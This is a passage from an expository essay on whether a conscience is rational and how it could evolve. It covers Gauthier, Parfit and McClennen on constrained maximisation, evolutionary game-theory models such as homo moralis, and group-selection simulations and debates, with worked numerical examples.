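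Gauthier also considered only two dispositions, and others might do better still. For example, the philosopher Peter Danielson described agents who cooperate with each other but exploit unconditional cooperators.

### From a rational disposition to a rational act

Suppose that constraint does benefit the agent, and that Ben has become a constrained maximiser. Ann has trusted him, and he could now keep everything. Gauthier argues that because Ben's disposition was rational, acting on it is rational too. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, stresses that Gauthier presents constrained maximisation as the correct theory of rational conduct, not merely as a useful thing to believe.

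The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted that it can be rational to acquire a disposition such as trustworthiness, but denied that acting on it is therefore rational. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, tests Gauthier's principle on threats. Two people live on a desert island, and each can read the other perfectly. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other's only defence is to become someone who ignores threats, since threatening such a person is pointless. But one day the first islander has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier's principle implies that it is rational to refuse and die, because it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats, and Gauthier at first accepted this implication.

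He later revised the principle so that a person need act on a disposition only if she still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better. Parfit then changed the example so that the disposition has already saved the victim's life once, which means that acquiring it did make his life go better. A rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the victim will soon be free if he hands over the coconut, but under the revised principle he should still refuse.

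Gauthier could escape this by saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only while the agent still benefits from having it. Parfit argues that Gauthier would then lose his defence of keeping promises. Ben benefits from being trustworthy while Ann is deciding whether to trust him. Once she has trusted him, he would benefit from losing the disposition just long enough to keep everything, provided that he can do so secretly and is not negotiating another agreement then.

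In another of Parfit's examples, based on an idea of Schelling's, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such behaviour benefited the man because it convinced the robber that threats were useless. But Parfit supposes that the robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts then achieves nothing, yet Gauthier's principle still implies that it is rational, because it results from an advantageous state of mind.

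These examples undermine the general principle that an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition, but they do not directly show that keeping a costly promise is irrational. Someone might defend a narrower principle that covers promises but not threats or insanity. But that principle would need its own justification, because having the disposition brings the same advantage in all three cases.

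Gauthier also argued that people would be better off if they accepted his view. Parfit replies that a belief can be useful but false, as Gauthier allowed when he imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality. The philosopher Shelly Kagan put the problem as a dilemma. If the ordinary self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two conflict. If the ordinary theory is false, it does not matter that it implies we should believe Gauthier's.

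Another argument came from nuclear deterrence. Gauthier held that anyone who accepts a policy as rational cannot consistently call the acts it requires irrational. The philosopher David Lewis argued instead that it might be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Parfit agrees with Lewis. The intention deters the attacker, and in cases like Ben's, where the act does take place, the act is an unwelcome side effect of a useful disposition. By 2013, Gauthier had given up constrained maximisation.

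### Changing the game

In *Why do people cooperate?*, the economist Binmore (2006) objects to an earlier step, the idea that people can reliably signal their dispositions, which he attributes to both Gauthier and Frank. He says arguments that depend on this idea commit the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy", and observes that newspapers are full of successful deceit. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes transparency, but translucency allows for a lot of deceit. Whether constraint benefits an agent depends on how much larger p is than q.

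Gauthier later withdrew the claim that people cannot hide their dispositions. He suggested instead that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely outweigh the disadvantages. Parfit asks what those benefits could be for someone who can get away with insincerity, apart from peace of mind and a good conscience.

Sugden reports that Binmore had also called Gauthier's position inconsistent with the logic of game theory. The complaint is that Gauthier changes the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither player's choice affects the other's. Gauthier's players acquire dispositions beforehand, and those dispositions affect how their partners treat them. Becoming constrained may be the best move in that larger game, but this does not refute the dominance argument, because a player who has reached the dilemma itself still earns more by defecting.

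Sugden replies that the charge of inconsistency depends on what the payoffs mean. If they describe whatever a player would choose in the game, then choosing to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma is a contradiction. Sugden takes them to describe what each player would prefer if no other rational agent were involved. This leaves open whether a rational player would always choose the act with the higher payoff. Gauthier's claim is therefore coherent, but Sugden's argument does not show that it is true.

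### Resolute choice

McClennen proposed a different way to connect the disposition with the act. A resolute chooser makes a plan and later prefers to carry it out because it was the plan. If Ben considers only the outcomes, he prefers getting 3 to getting 2. But he may prefer to share when he thinks of sharing as the last step of a plan that led Ann to trust him. Because he then does what he most wants to do at the time, McClennen thinks it is somewhat misleading to call such a person a constrained maximiser.

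The plan is also in Ben's interest, since Ann would not have trusted him without it. He would have preferred to be trusted and then keep everything, but he could not have done that if she could see what he was going to do.

This removes the conflict between what Ben prefers and what he does, but McClennen still has to show that the preference is rational. He argues that preferences that change with context can be useful and therefore rational. Parfit's objection applies again, because the preference was useful before Ann decided, and it is not clear why Ben should keep it afterwards. If he simply keeps it, sharing is rational by ordinary standards, given what he now wants, and he is much like the Ben whose guilt made sharing worth more to him than cheating.

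### What depends on the answer

Frank's theory does not depend on settling this dispute, because it requires only that people with a conscience do well enough on average. That could be true even if every act of conscience that left someone worse off were irrational. Gauthier wanted to show people who care only about their own interests that they have reason to act morally even when it is worse for them. If Parfit is right, he showed at most that they have reason to become trustworthy. That follows from the ordinary self-interest theory, as Parfit points out, because becoming trustworthy is itself an act that benefits them.

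The dispute also affects whether maximisers could become trustworthy by deciding to. Gauthier thought that people could not intend to retaliate if they believed that retaliating would be irrational. Parfit thinks that people can sometimes acquire a disposition they believe it would be irrational to act on, but grants that they might need hypnosis or drugs to do so. Adopting Gauthier's theory might make the disposition easier to acquire, but it is hard to believe a theory only because believing it would be useful. So a maximiser might see the advantages of having a conscience and still be unable to acquire one.

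## What selection favours when motives are hidden

People who cannot choose to have a conscience may still have inherited one or learned it as children. Whether such consciences last depends on how well their owners do. Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menachem Yaari introduced in 1992 and Güth developed in 1995. People in these models act on their preferences, which may include guilt or concern for others, but material payoffs alone determine which preferences spread. Ben shares with Ann because keeping everything would make him feel worse, but whether his type becomes more or less common depends on his material payoff of 2.

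Alger and Weibull (2016), in *Morality*, give three conditions under which selection favours pure self-interest: the population is very large, people do not know one another's motives, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Families and small communities often violate the first two, and the third rarely holds exactly anywhere.

### Hidden motives and random partners

When motives are hidden, nobody can treat a conscientious partner differently from a selfish one. If partners also meet at random, both types face the same mixture of cooperation and defection. A selfish agent who knows that mixture chooses whatever earns the most for itself against it, so no other type can earn more.

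A type with a conscience can still earn as much as a selfish type if its conscience doesn't change what it does. Ao and Wu's conditional cooperators end up in this position when there are no AI agents. If they make up 60 per cent of the population and cooperate, they earn 1.8 on average and selfish players earn 3.4, so their share falls. Once it drops below half, they defect like everyone else, so both types earn the same and selection favours neither.

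Several theorems generalise the argument. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, assumed that types with higher material payoffs grow faster and that nobody can observe types. They found that self-interested preferences are globally stable in a large set of environments, meaning that the population moves towards them from any starting mixture.

In *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, Ely and Yilankaya model randomly matched people who can have any preferences over the outcomes of a game. When selection acts on the material payoffs of what people do, their combined play must end up as a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning that nobody could earn more by acting differently alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is universal defection. In an assurance game, mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, so hidden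 motives do not rule it out there.

In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya kept random matching but varied the chance that a player observes the partner's preferences. According to *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, they found that self-interested behaviour is robust when preferences are completely hidden, but only efficient outcomes can survive when preferences are fully visible. An outcome is efficient here if the players could not earn more by all switching to the same alternative strategy.

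Cooperation can spread even when motives are rarely visible. Suppose that in one meeting in a hundred, both partners learn each other's motives for certain. A newcomer to a population of defectors could cooperate only when she sees that her partner is of her own kind, and defect otherwise. She earns 3 instead of 1 in those meetings and loses nothing in the rest, so her type spreads.

This works only if the signal is clear. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that when a signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium remains stable, however often people receive the signal. Mutual defection is a strict equilibrium because anyone who departs from it alone loses. While newcomers are rare, a weak signal leaves the chance of having met another one close to zero, and cooperating earns more than the defectors' payoff of 1 only if that chance is above a third.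 The origin of conscience in Frank's model likewise depended on a few clear signals that cheats could not produce at all.

### Motives that others can see

When motives are fully visible, a person can benefit from having motives that depart from self-interest, because they change what other people do. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, show that this is normally true in games where players choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to work.

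One of their examples, with numbers filled in, shows why. Two partners each choose how much effort to put into a joint project. A partner who puts in x while the other puts in y earns x(12 + y/2 − x), so each gains more from working when the other works hard. If both maximise their own earnings, each puts in 8 and earns 64. Now suppose one partner overestimates the return to her own effort, as if the 12 were 13. If her partner doesn't know this, he still puts in 8. She puts in 8.5 and earns 63.75, slightly less than before. If he can see that she will work harder, he raises his own effort to about 8.13, and she earns about 64.28.

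A small bias directly reduces its owner's payoff very little, because her payoff hardly changes when her effort is slightly off the best level. The partner's response usually more than makes up for this loss if the bias goes in the right direction. Heifetz and colleagues prove that for almost every game of this kind and almost every kind of bias, some degree of that bias benefits its owner, so selection does not lead to a population of pure maximisers.

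But it need not lead to a moral population either. In the joint project, the formula of Heifetz and colleagues implies that the bias settles at about 1.1, and each partner earns 66.6 instead of 64. If the partners are rivals, so that one's effort reduces the other's return by the same amount, selection again favours overconfidence, but each earns 22.3, less than the 23.0 that two maximisers earn. A visible bias spreads if it makes others act in ways that help its owner, whether or not those others benefit. In the ultimatum game, for example, the responder's anger wins the responder a larger share.

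The theorem does not cover games with only a few actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, simulated that case. Each agent puts a weight between 0 and 1 on its partner's payoff and the rest on its own, and sees its partner's weight perfectly. Two thresholds on an agent's own weight determine how it plays. Above (T − R)/(T − S), it prefers to cooperate with a cooperator, and above (P − S)/(T − S), it prefers to cooperate even with a defector.

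With the standard payoffs, these thresholds are 0.4 and 0.2. Agents with a weight below 0.2 always defect, and those above 0.4 always cooperate. Agents in between would cooperate with a defector but defect on a cooperator, so no value of the weight produces a conditional cooperator. If mutual cooperation pays 4.5 instead of 3, the first threshold falls to 0.1, and agents with weights between 0.1 and 0.2 cooperate with altruists and defect on selfish agents. In the simulations, where T was 5, cooperation evolved when R was above 4. With P at 1 and S at 0, conditional cooperators can exist under exactly the same condition.

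Visible altruism therefore spreads in this model only when some altruists can refuse to be exploited. Their refusal lowers the payoff of selfish agents, who become rarer but still do not cooperate, because defection remains their dominant strategy.

Other kinds of visible morality may also last. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025) used the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgement rests on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They represented each foundation as a change to the payoffs of two-player, two-action games. Fairness, for example, adds value to outcomes in which the players earn similar amounts. When partners are matched at random, every such game has at least two stable moral principles, so people with different moralities can coexist.

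Avataneo and colleagues also examined moral overdrive, in which the moral part of a person's preferences completely outweighs the material part. It can survive in some games, but in those games it never raises the average payoff above what self-interested players would get.

Most of these models assume that agents always play a Nash equilibrium given their preferences. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* criticises this assumption because it artificially restricts the strategies available to agents. For instance, a selfish agent in such a model cannot follow a rule of cooperating with everyone who follows the same rule.

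### Partial morality where like meets like

Even when motives stay hidden, selection can favour some morality if people tend to meet others with similar motives. Neighbours often share a background, business partners may know each other from college, and children pick up values from the people around them. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) asked which preferences are stable in these conditions.

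Their answer is a person they call homo moralis, who gives some weight to her own payoff and some to a question associated with Immanuel Kant: what would happen if others acted as she does? For two players, let π(x, y) be the material payoff from doing x when the partner does y. Homo moralis maximises

(1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x),

where κ is her moral weight. At κ = 0 she is a maximiser. At κ = 1 she is what Alger and Weibull call homo kantiensis, who does whatever would earn her the most if everybody did it.

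In the donation game, cooperating costs a partly moral player c, whatever her partner does. She also counts the benefit b she would receive if her partner copied her, and gives it a moral weight of κ. She therefore cooperates if κb > c, or κ > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, κ must exceed one third. Her decision depends on the cost but not on what her partner does. If c rises to 2, the threshold rises to two thirds, so a weight of one half is no longer enough.

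Selection leads to a similar inequality. Let r be the degree of assortment, which for a very rare type is the chance that its partner is of the same type. A rare cooperator among defectors always pays c and receives b in a share r of her meetings, so she earns more than the defectors if rb > c. Biologists know this condition as Hamilton's rule, with r standing for genetic relatedness. With b = 3 and c = 1, average payoffs are:

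| Assortment (r) | Rare cooperator among defectors, who earn 0 | Rare defector among cooperators, who earn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 3 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 2.4 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Cooperation spreads and resists defectors when r exceeds one third. A person whose moral weight equals r will cooperate in exactly these cases. Alger and Weibull proved more generally that the stable moral weight equals the degree of assortment. If almost everyone has that weight, a newcomer trying to earn as much as possible can do no better than copy them. This does not require one group to outcompete another.

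When partners are matched at random, r is zero, so the stable moral weight is also zero and the earlier result about self-interest holds again. Alger and Weibull find that pure self-interest is unstable whenever assortment is positive. This applies only where a slight moral weight changes behaviour. In the donation game above, someone with a weight of 0.2 defects just as a maximiser does, so neither has an advantage. Where people can choose how much to contribute, a small moral weight may lead to a small contribution, which can change payoffs.

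Homo moralis is easy to confuse with an altruist, who cares about how her action affects the other person, but the two don't always behave alike. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) compares them in several games. Against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, the moralist prefers cooperation to defection if the weight she gives to morality is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is one half with the standard payoffs. For an altruist who counts her own payoff in full to prefer cooperation, she must give her partner's payoff a weight of at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is two thirds with the same payoffs.

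*Universalization and altruism* (Laslier 2023) connects Kantian and altruistic motives by supposing that people choose before they know which role they will have. In that setting, any stable pattern of choices among partial Kantians in which no one randomizes is also stable among altruists, but the reverse does not hold.

A moderate moral weight can make cooperation harder when the same two people meet repeatedly. Suppose each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Two maximisers can sustain cooperation this way if they value each future round at least half as much as the one before. Suppose instead that both players have a moral weight of 0.4. Defecting on a cooperator is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 to such a player, more than the 3 from cooperating, so she is still tempted to defect. But against a defector, cooperating is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to her, compared with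 1 for defecting. She would therefore not carry out the punishment, and because her partner knows this, the threat does not deter defection.

Alger and Weibull take assortment as given, but people partly choose whom they deal with. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* shows how this changes which preferences succeed. Selfish pairs may get stuck in arrangements that waste part of what they could earn. People who care only about a pair's total payoff avoid that waste, but may accept a very unequal split. If motives are visible, someone who puts the total first and her own share second can do better by leaving a bad partner for someone like herself and splitting the total equally.

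If motives are hidden, she can't be sure who will accept her offer, and may stay in the bad match. People with a parochial morality, who value only dealings with their own kind and aim for the highest joint payoff within them, have nothing to lose by leaving outsiders. On average they earn at least as much as any rival type, so theirs is the morality that succeeds in this model when motives are hidden.

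### Kantians and maximisers in the same population

Whether Kantians drive out maximisers depends on the game as well as on assortment. Let m now be the share of full Kantians, who always cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and let the rest be maximisers. A Kantian meets another with probability r + (1 − r)m, and a maximiser meets a Kantian with probability (1 − r)m. In the donation game, Kantians earn rb − c more than maximisers, whatever the value of m. With b = 3 and c = 1, Kantians take over if r is above one third and disappear if it is below.

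With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Kantians earn 3r − 1 − (1 − r)m more than maximisers on average, where m is the Kantian share of the population. This advantage shrinks as m rises. If r is 0.4, both types average 1.8 when Kantians make up one third of the population. Below that share Kantians gain ground, and above it they lose ground, so the two types coexist. Kantians take over only if r is at least one half. The maximisers defect throughout, and the Kantians persist because they benefit from one another's cooperation.

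In coordination games, Kantians can change what maximisers do. The economist John Roemer claimed that "in games of pure coordination, Kantians drive Nashers to extinction", meaning players who choose the best response to what others do. *Do Kantians drive others to extinction* (Laslier, 2020) used an explicit model of evolution to show that this does not always happen.

Maximisers can survive, for example, when two people who both follow convention A earn 3 each, two who follow B earn 1 each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. A population of maximisers may be stuck with B, since anyone who switched alone would get nothing. Altruism doesn't help, because the partner would get nothing either. A full Kantian chooses A anyway, because A would be better if everybody chose it.

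If partners meet at random and Kantians make up a share m of the population, following A earns 3m on average and following B earns 1 − m, so A earns more once m exceeds one quarter. Below that share, Kantians earn less than maximisers and decline. Above it, maximisers gain by switching to A, and once they have all switched, everyone earns 3. The Kantians have then brought the maximisers to the better convention, but have no further advantage over them. This works only because following the Kantians' example becomes profitable once enough people do it, which is not true in the prisoner's dilemma.

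### Kantian motives in experiments

In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) looked for Kantian motives in the laboratory. Subjects played social dilemmas, and the researchers estimated which combination of motives best explained each person's choices. The motives included the Kantian concern, a dislike of earning more than the other person, and a dislike of earning less.

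Subjects' preferences varied considerably, but two or three types described them well. Every type combined some Kantian concern with one or both of the dislikes. This supports the idea that people ask what would happen if others did the same, even when they also care about how payoffs compare. It does not show that assortment produced the motive, since a moral education could lead people to make the same choices.

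The variety among subjects is also hard to reconcile with the theory. As Avataneo and colleagues point out, earlier models in which selection acts on individuals predict that everyone will be equally moral. Their own model allows several moralities to coexist, but it assumes that others can see a person's motives. The theory faces another difficulty if the payoffs in the formula for homo moralis are sums of money, because her preferences then depend only on monetary outcomes. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a review of models of social behaviour, lists several experimental regularities that no such preferences can explain, and considers preferences that also depend on the language describing a choice.

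### Choosing a morality during play

People also seem to argue with themselves about whether to do the right thing, which a fixed moral weight does not capture. In *Angels and devils on our shoulders*, Gouri Suresh and Studtmann (2025) object that in evolutionary models, selection settles a player's preferences before the game begins, so she has no say in her own morality. They also object that these models treat morality as a means to material success.

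In this framework, a player chooses a moral principle along with an action. In the prisoner's dilemma she can judge outcomes selfishly or with empathy, and in a public goods game, where people contribute to a common pot, she can be selfish or reason as a Kantian. She may randomise between the two principles. The game's payoffs determine the probabilities, with no separate parameter for how moral she is. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma becomes more likely as the stakes rise and less likely as the temptation to defect rises. In the public goods game, cooperation increases with the return on contributions, but at a diminishing rate.

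Gouri Suresh and Studtmann report that these patterns largely match experimental findings. Their framework could also explain why the same person sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects. In an earlier model by the economist Julio Rotemberg, players chose whatever degree of altruism would earn them the most, much as Gauthier's agents chose a disposition. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann's players have no such underlying selfish purpose.

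The framework does not explain how people who deliberate in this way would survive selection. If they meet random partners who cannot see how they deliberate, anyone who always listens to the devil earns more in the prisoner's dilemma than someone who sometimes listens to the angel. Being free to choose a morality does not remove that disadvantage, so these agents also need assortment or some visible sign of their character to survive.

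## The case that conscience spreads through competition between groups

A conscience that puts people at a disadvantage within their group can still become more common if groups with more conscientious members grow faster. Charles Darwin thought that tribes with many brave and loyal members "would spread and be victorious over other tribes". This requires conscientious people to be concentrated in some groups, which is a form of assortment.

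Suppose the members of two equal-sized groups play the prisoner's dilemma only within their own group. In one group 90 per cent cooperate, and in the other 10 per cent do. Cooperators earn less than defectors in both groups, 2.7 against 4.6 in the cooperative group and 0.3 against 1.4 in the other. But nine in ten cooperators live in the cooperative group, so cooperators average 2.46 overall and defectors 1.72. If groups grow in line with their earnings, cooperators rise from 50 to 59 per cent of the total population in one generation, although their share falls within each group.

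This requires a large difference between the groups. If cooperators made up 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other, they would average 2.04 and defectors 2.28. Because defectors' share grows inside every group, they eventually take over unless something keeps renewing the difference.

### A shared benefit that defectors can lose

Odouard and colleagues asked whether a conscience could help renew it. In their simulations, cooperating costs an agent c and adds a larger benefit b to a pot, which the group divides equally among everyone it has not caught defecting. Each agent's chance of being seen is drawn separately every round, uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent knows this chance. About half of all actions therefore go unseen.

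Let c be 1. If a share is worth 1.25, a maximiser cooperates only when his chance of being seen is at least 80 per cent, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. In any round, 20 per cent of maximisers meet this condition. If a share is worth 2.5, a chance of 40 per cent is enough, so 60 per cent of maximisers cooperate.

When most of the group cooperates, agents with a conscience all do so too, which makes the share larger. The effect on maximisers can be considerable. The table applies these rules to a large group in which nobody makes mistakes, and gives the highest level of cooperation among maximisers that can sustain itself:

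| Benefit b, when c = 1 | Maximisers cooperating, no conscience in the group | Maximisers cooperating, 10 per cent of the group with a conscience |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 3.25 | 0% | 51% |
| 3.5 | 50% | 57% |
| 4 | 63% | 66% |

At b = 3.25, maximisers on their own never produce a large enough share to keep themselves cooperating. If 10 per cent of the group cooperates out of conscience, the share settles at about 2.03 and half of the maximisers cooperate too. Maximisers can sustain cooperation without help when b is 3.5 or higher, and 10 per cent is too few to make a difference when b is 3.

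However, a group in which nobody cooperates can also stay that way at every value in the table. Agents with a conscience don't change this, because they calculate like maximisers until a majority cooperates. Some groups must first reach a majority in another way, such as by chance, before competition between groups can spread their cooperation.

### The two simulations

Odouard and colleagues tested this in two simulations. An early version of the simpler one had 80 groups of 40 agents. At the start, 2 per cent of agents had a conscience, and the rest were split equally between maximisers and agents who always defected. For comparison, other runs replaced the conscientious 2 per cent with unconditional cooperators. Most settings had about 80 runs of 50,000 rounds each.

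The version the team published in 2023 had 60 groups of 35 agents and ran for 15,000 rounds, six times at each setting. It kept the 2 per cent starting shares but made conscience more gradual. While most of the group cooperated, conscientious agents placed less and less weight on the cost of cooperating, and when most defected, they gradually returned to calculation. The other agents began with a range of attitudes to cooperation, but those far from pure calculation quickly died out.

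Groups pair up at random and fight about once every four lifetimes. A group's chance of winning equals its average payoff divided by the sum of the two groups' averages, and a copy of the winner replaces the loser. In the example with b = 3.25, the cooperative group averages 2.25 per member and a group without cooperation averages 1, so the cooperative group wins about 69 per cent of the time. Agents also move between groups, often enough that about half die outside the group they were born in.

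The other simulation starts with ten groups of 20 agents on a grid of 100 squares. Agents look for food on their own square or a neighbouring one, and earn less on crowded squares. Cooperative groups grow, spread onto nearby squares and found new groups there. Groups compete by taking up resources, without needing to fight.

The two simulations gave similar results. When b was low, cooperation hardly rose above the 5 per cent that came from agents' mistakes. When b was high, cooperation flourished with or without conscience. Conscience made a significant difference in between, at ratios of b to c of 3.25 to 3.5 in the simpler simulation and 3 to 3.5 in the spatial one. In most of these cases, it at least doubled the amount of cooperation above the error rate.

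Most of the increase in cooperation came from agents without a conscience. At the ratios where conscience helped most, only about 10 per cent of agents had one. In the spatial simulation, conscience raised total cooperation even at a ratio of 3, where conscientious agents cooperated less than the others.

### Why cooperation spreads further than conscience

The paper's title, *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, refers to three effects. Conscience polarises groups because conscientious members follow the majority in their group. If 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another cooperate, conscientious members push the first group towards full cooperation and the second towards none. Competition between groups can only act on differences between them, and polarisation makes those differences larger.

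Conscience helps cooperation get started when it is very low everywhere. Groups with many conscientious members vary more in how much they cooperate, so a few become unusually cooperative, outcompete others and spread. In the early version, cooperation was proportionally more likely to take off when over 30 per cent of the population had a conscience. The published simulations showed this effect clearly only on the grid. Odouard and colleagues suggest that distance keeps neighbouring clusters of groups different for longer, while random mixing makes groups alike.

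The stabilising effect was strong in both simulations. In the simpler one, groups with high cooperation stayed that way 96 per cent of the time if more than a fifth of their members had a conscience, and 76 per cent of the time otherwise. But conscientious groups that had fallen into defection were slightly less likely to recover, as expected if members follow the majority.

In *New study helps explain why people cooperate when no one is looking* (2023), an announcement from the Santa Fe Institute, Odouard explains that one group with many cooperators is enough to start outcompeting the rest. This explains the spread of cooperation better than the spread of conscience, because in the published simulations, groups with more conscience were more extreme and no more cooperative on average. Odouard and colleagues had expected cooperative groups to contain more conscientious agents, so that the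 success of those groups would make conscience more common.

Conscience also declines where cooperation is high. In the cooperative group with b = 3.25, an agent with a conscience earns 2.03 per round and a maximiser earns 2.28, because the maximiser does not cooperate when it is unlikely to be seen. Both earn much more than the 1 they would get in a group without cooperation, but the maximiser leaves more offspring within the group. Where most agents defect, conscientious agents behave like maximisers and lose nothing, so they can become more common by chance.

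Cooperation and conscience therefore rise and fall in turn. Other agents keep cooperating for a while after conscience becomes rarer, because the shared benefit is still large. When cooperation falls, conscience can recover. In the simpler simulation, about a third of agents had a conscience at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3, but this did little to increase cooperation because those agents mostly followed a norm of defecting. At higher ratios, agents with a conscience cooperated more and became rarer.

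The design also partly explains why conscience survives. One newborn in a hundred gets a random type, and a third of these get a conscience, so conscience can become very rare but can't disappear for good.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The comparison runs also included competition between groups and punishment of defectors, so the extra cooperation was due to conscience. But Odouard and colleagues report that conscience had no effect unless both were present. They contrast their results with an earlier model by Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman, in which copying the majority generally did not help cooperation to evolve. That model had no punishment, and it completely reshuffled the groups every generation, which prevented lasting differences between them.

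Punishment is unusually easy in these simulations, because excluding a defector doesn't lower the others' payoffs and nobody can refuse to take part. If exclusion worked on only half of the defectors the group saw, a share of 2.5 would make only 20 per cent of maximisers cooperate, down from 60 per cent. Some benefits are also hard to withhold. Hunters can refuse to give meat to a man who stayed at home, but a village can't easily leave one household undefended.

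When punishing also harms the punisher, people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. Many theorists concluded that only competition between groups could solve this problem. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) disagree in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*. In their simulations, each agent inherits a probability of punishing free riders, and free riders cooperate whenever someone who has punished them is present. Agents also belong to several overlapping groups, so a punisher keeps meeting free riders who have not yet learned to cooperate with him.

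In the model by Krasnow and colleagues, free riders lost more by being punished than by cooperating, so they had a selfish reason to change. Under these conditions, punishment and cooperation evolved by individual selection, even in fairly large groups. This result removes one argument for group selection, but it also makes conscience less necessary, since punishers who benefit from the work they force out of free riders can sustain cooperation without it.

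The majority threshold protects conscientious agents from exploitation when cooperation is rare, so they survive bad times that would eliminate people who cooperate regardless of what others do. But it also means that a group needs a minimum share of conscientious agents to keep a majority cooperating, which is 6 per cent at b = 3.25. If their conscience required two thirds of the group to cooperate, the minimum would be 22 per cent, about twice the share they had where they were most effective.

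The model also leaves out any other advantage of conforming. People may follow the majority because it usually knows something useful, such as which plants are safe to eat. *The coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* assumes an advantage of this kind and finds that a readiness to follow norms can evolve through competition between cultural groups. Odouard and colleagues object that going to war or giving up food is an obvious sacrifice, so people would have little reason to copy it by mistake.

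### Whether group selection is strong enough

Most evolutionary biologists turned against group selection in the 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, George Williams and John Maynard Smith argued that it was an inherently weak force, and mathematical models seemed to show that it mattered only in a narrow range of conditions. The main difficulty was that selfish types grow faster inside each group, which Richard Dawkins later called "subversion from within".

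The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012) that selection will eliminate a tendency to sacrifice oneself for the group unless groups divide faster than their members have babies. A warrior who saves his village may also save himself and his family, so individual selection is enough to explain his courage. Pinker expects people to evolve a talent for persuading others to make sacrifices, and to preach a morality they intend for everyone but themselves. If he is right, widespread praise of conscience is poor evidence that many people have one.

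The economist Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, replied to the charge of weakness with a calculation. In his model, groups sometimes fight, the loser dies out, and the winner doubles in size and splits in two. Let F be the fraction of all genetic variation that lies between groups, c the cost of altruism to the altruist, and B the number of extra descendant groups that a wholly altruistic group leaves, compared with a wholly selfish one. In large groups, altruism spreads if

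F / (1 − F) > c / B.

Suppose a group has a 28 per cent chance of a fight in each generation, and altruism raises its chance of winning from 25 to 75 per cent. B is then 2 × 0.28 × 0.5, or 0.28. If 5 per cent of the variation lies between groups, altruism can spread as long as it reduces an individual's expected offspring by less than about 1.5 per cent. If 20 per cent lies between groups, the limit is 7 per cent. Altruism can spread in this example even though groups divide much less often than their members have children, so Pinker's condition is too strict for small sacrifices.

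These fights would kill 14 per cent of people per generation, the same as the average share of adult deaths that Bowles attributed to warfare among hunter-gatherers. His average comes from 15 archaeological and eight ethnographic estimates, which range from zero at a site in Niger to 46 per cent at one in Nubia. He concluded that conflict was deadly enough for forms of altruism that required quite large sacrifices to spread.

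In the earlier example, an agent with a conscience receives a payoff about 11 per cent lower than a maximiser's, a loss that exceeds both limits. The models differ too much for an exact comparison, but this fits the finding that conscience remained a minority trait.

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Super-additive cooperation* that for competition between groups to spread cooperation, cooperative groups must fight uncooperative ones and win. The number of people who died in wars is therefore not enough to show that this happened. If cooperative groups mostly fight their own equally cooperative descendants, victory changes little. In simulations with 24 people per group, competition between groups sustained cooperation by itself only if few people migrated, small differences in resources reliably decided the outcome, and groups kept the gains from cooperation until they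 competed. Otherwise the groups became too similar or the more cooperative ones gained too little.

Culture may keep groups more distinct than genes do. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* compared 49 cultural traits among 759 people, including some Turkana. Differences between ethnic groups accounted for 9 to 22 per cent of the variation, while differences between clans or territorial sections of the same ethnic group accounted for at most 6 per cent. Conflict between ethnic groups can therefore select for cooperative norms more strongly than feuds between clans can.

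Pinker objects that calling this natural selection adds little to ordinary history, because groups adopt new institutions deliberately and often succeed by gaining wealth or territory without producing descendant groups that copy them. In Odouard and colleagues' simulations, however, such reproduction is built in, since winners are copied exactly or found new groups. Pinker's objection is weaker against the claim that cooperative norms spread when successful societies expand, but an expanding society might spread effective policing just as easily as conscience.

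Efferson and colleagues found that competition between groups sustained cooperation much better when members also met repeatedly. Repeated interaction alone failed because strategies that gave somewhat less to generous partners could spread and undermine cooperation. Competition between groups limited these strategies, even when only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies lay between groups. Together, the two could sustain high cooperation under a wide range of conditions in which neither was enough alone.

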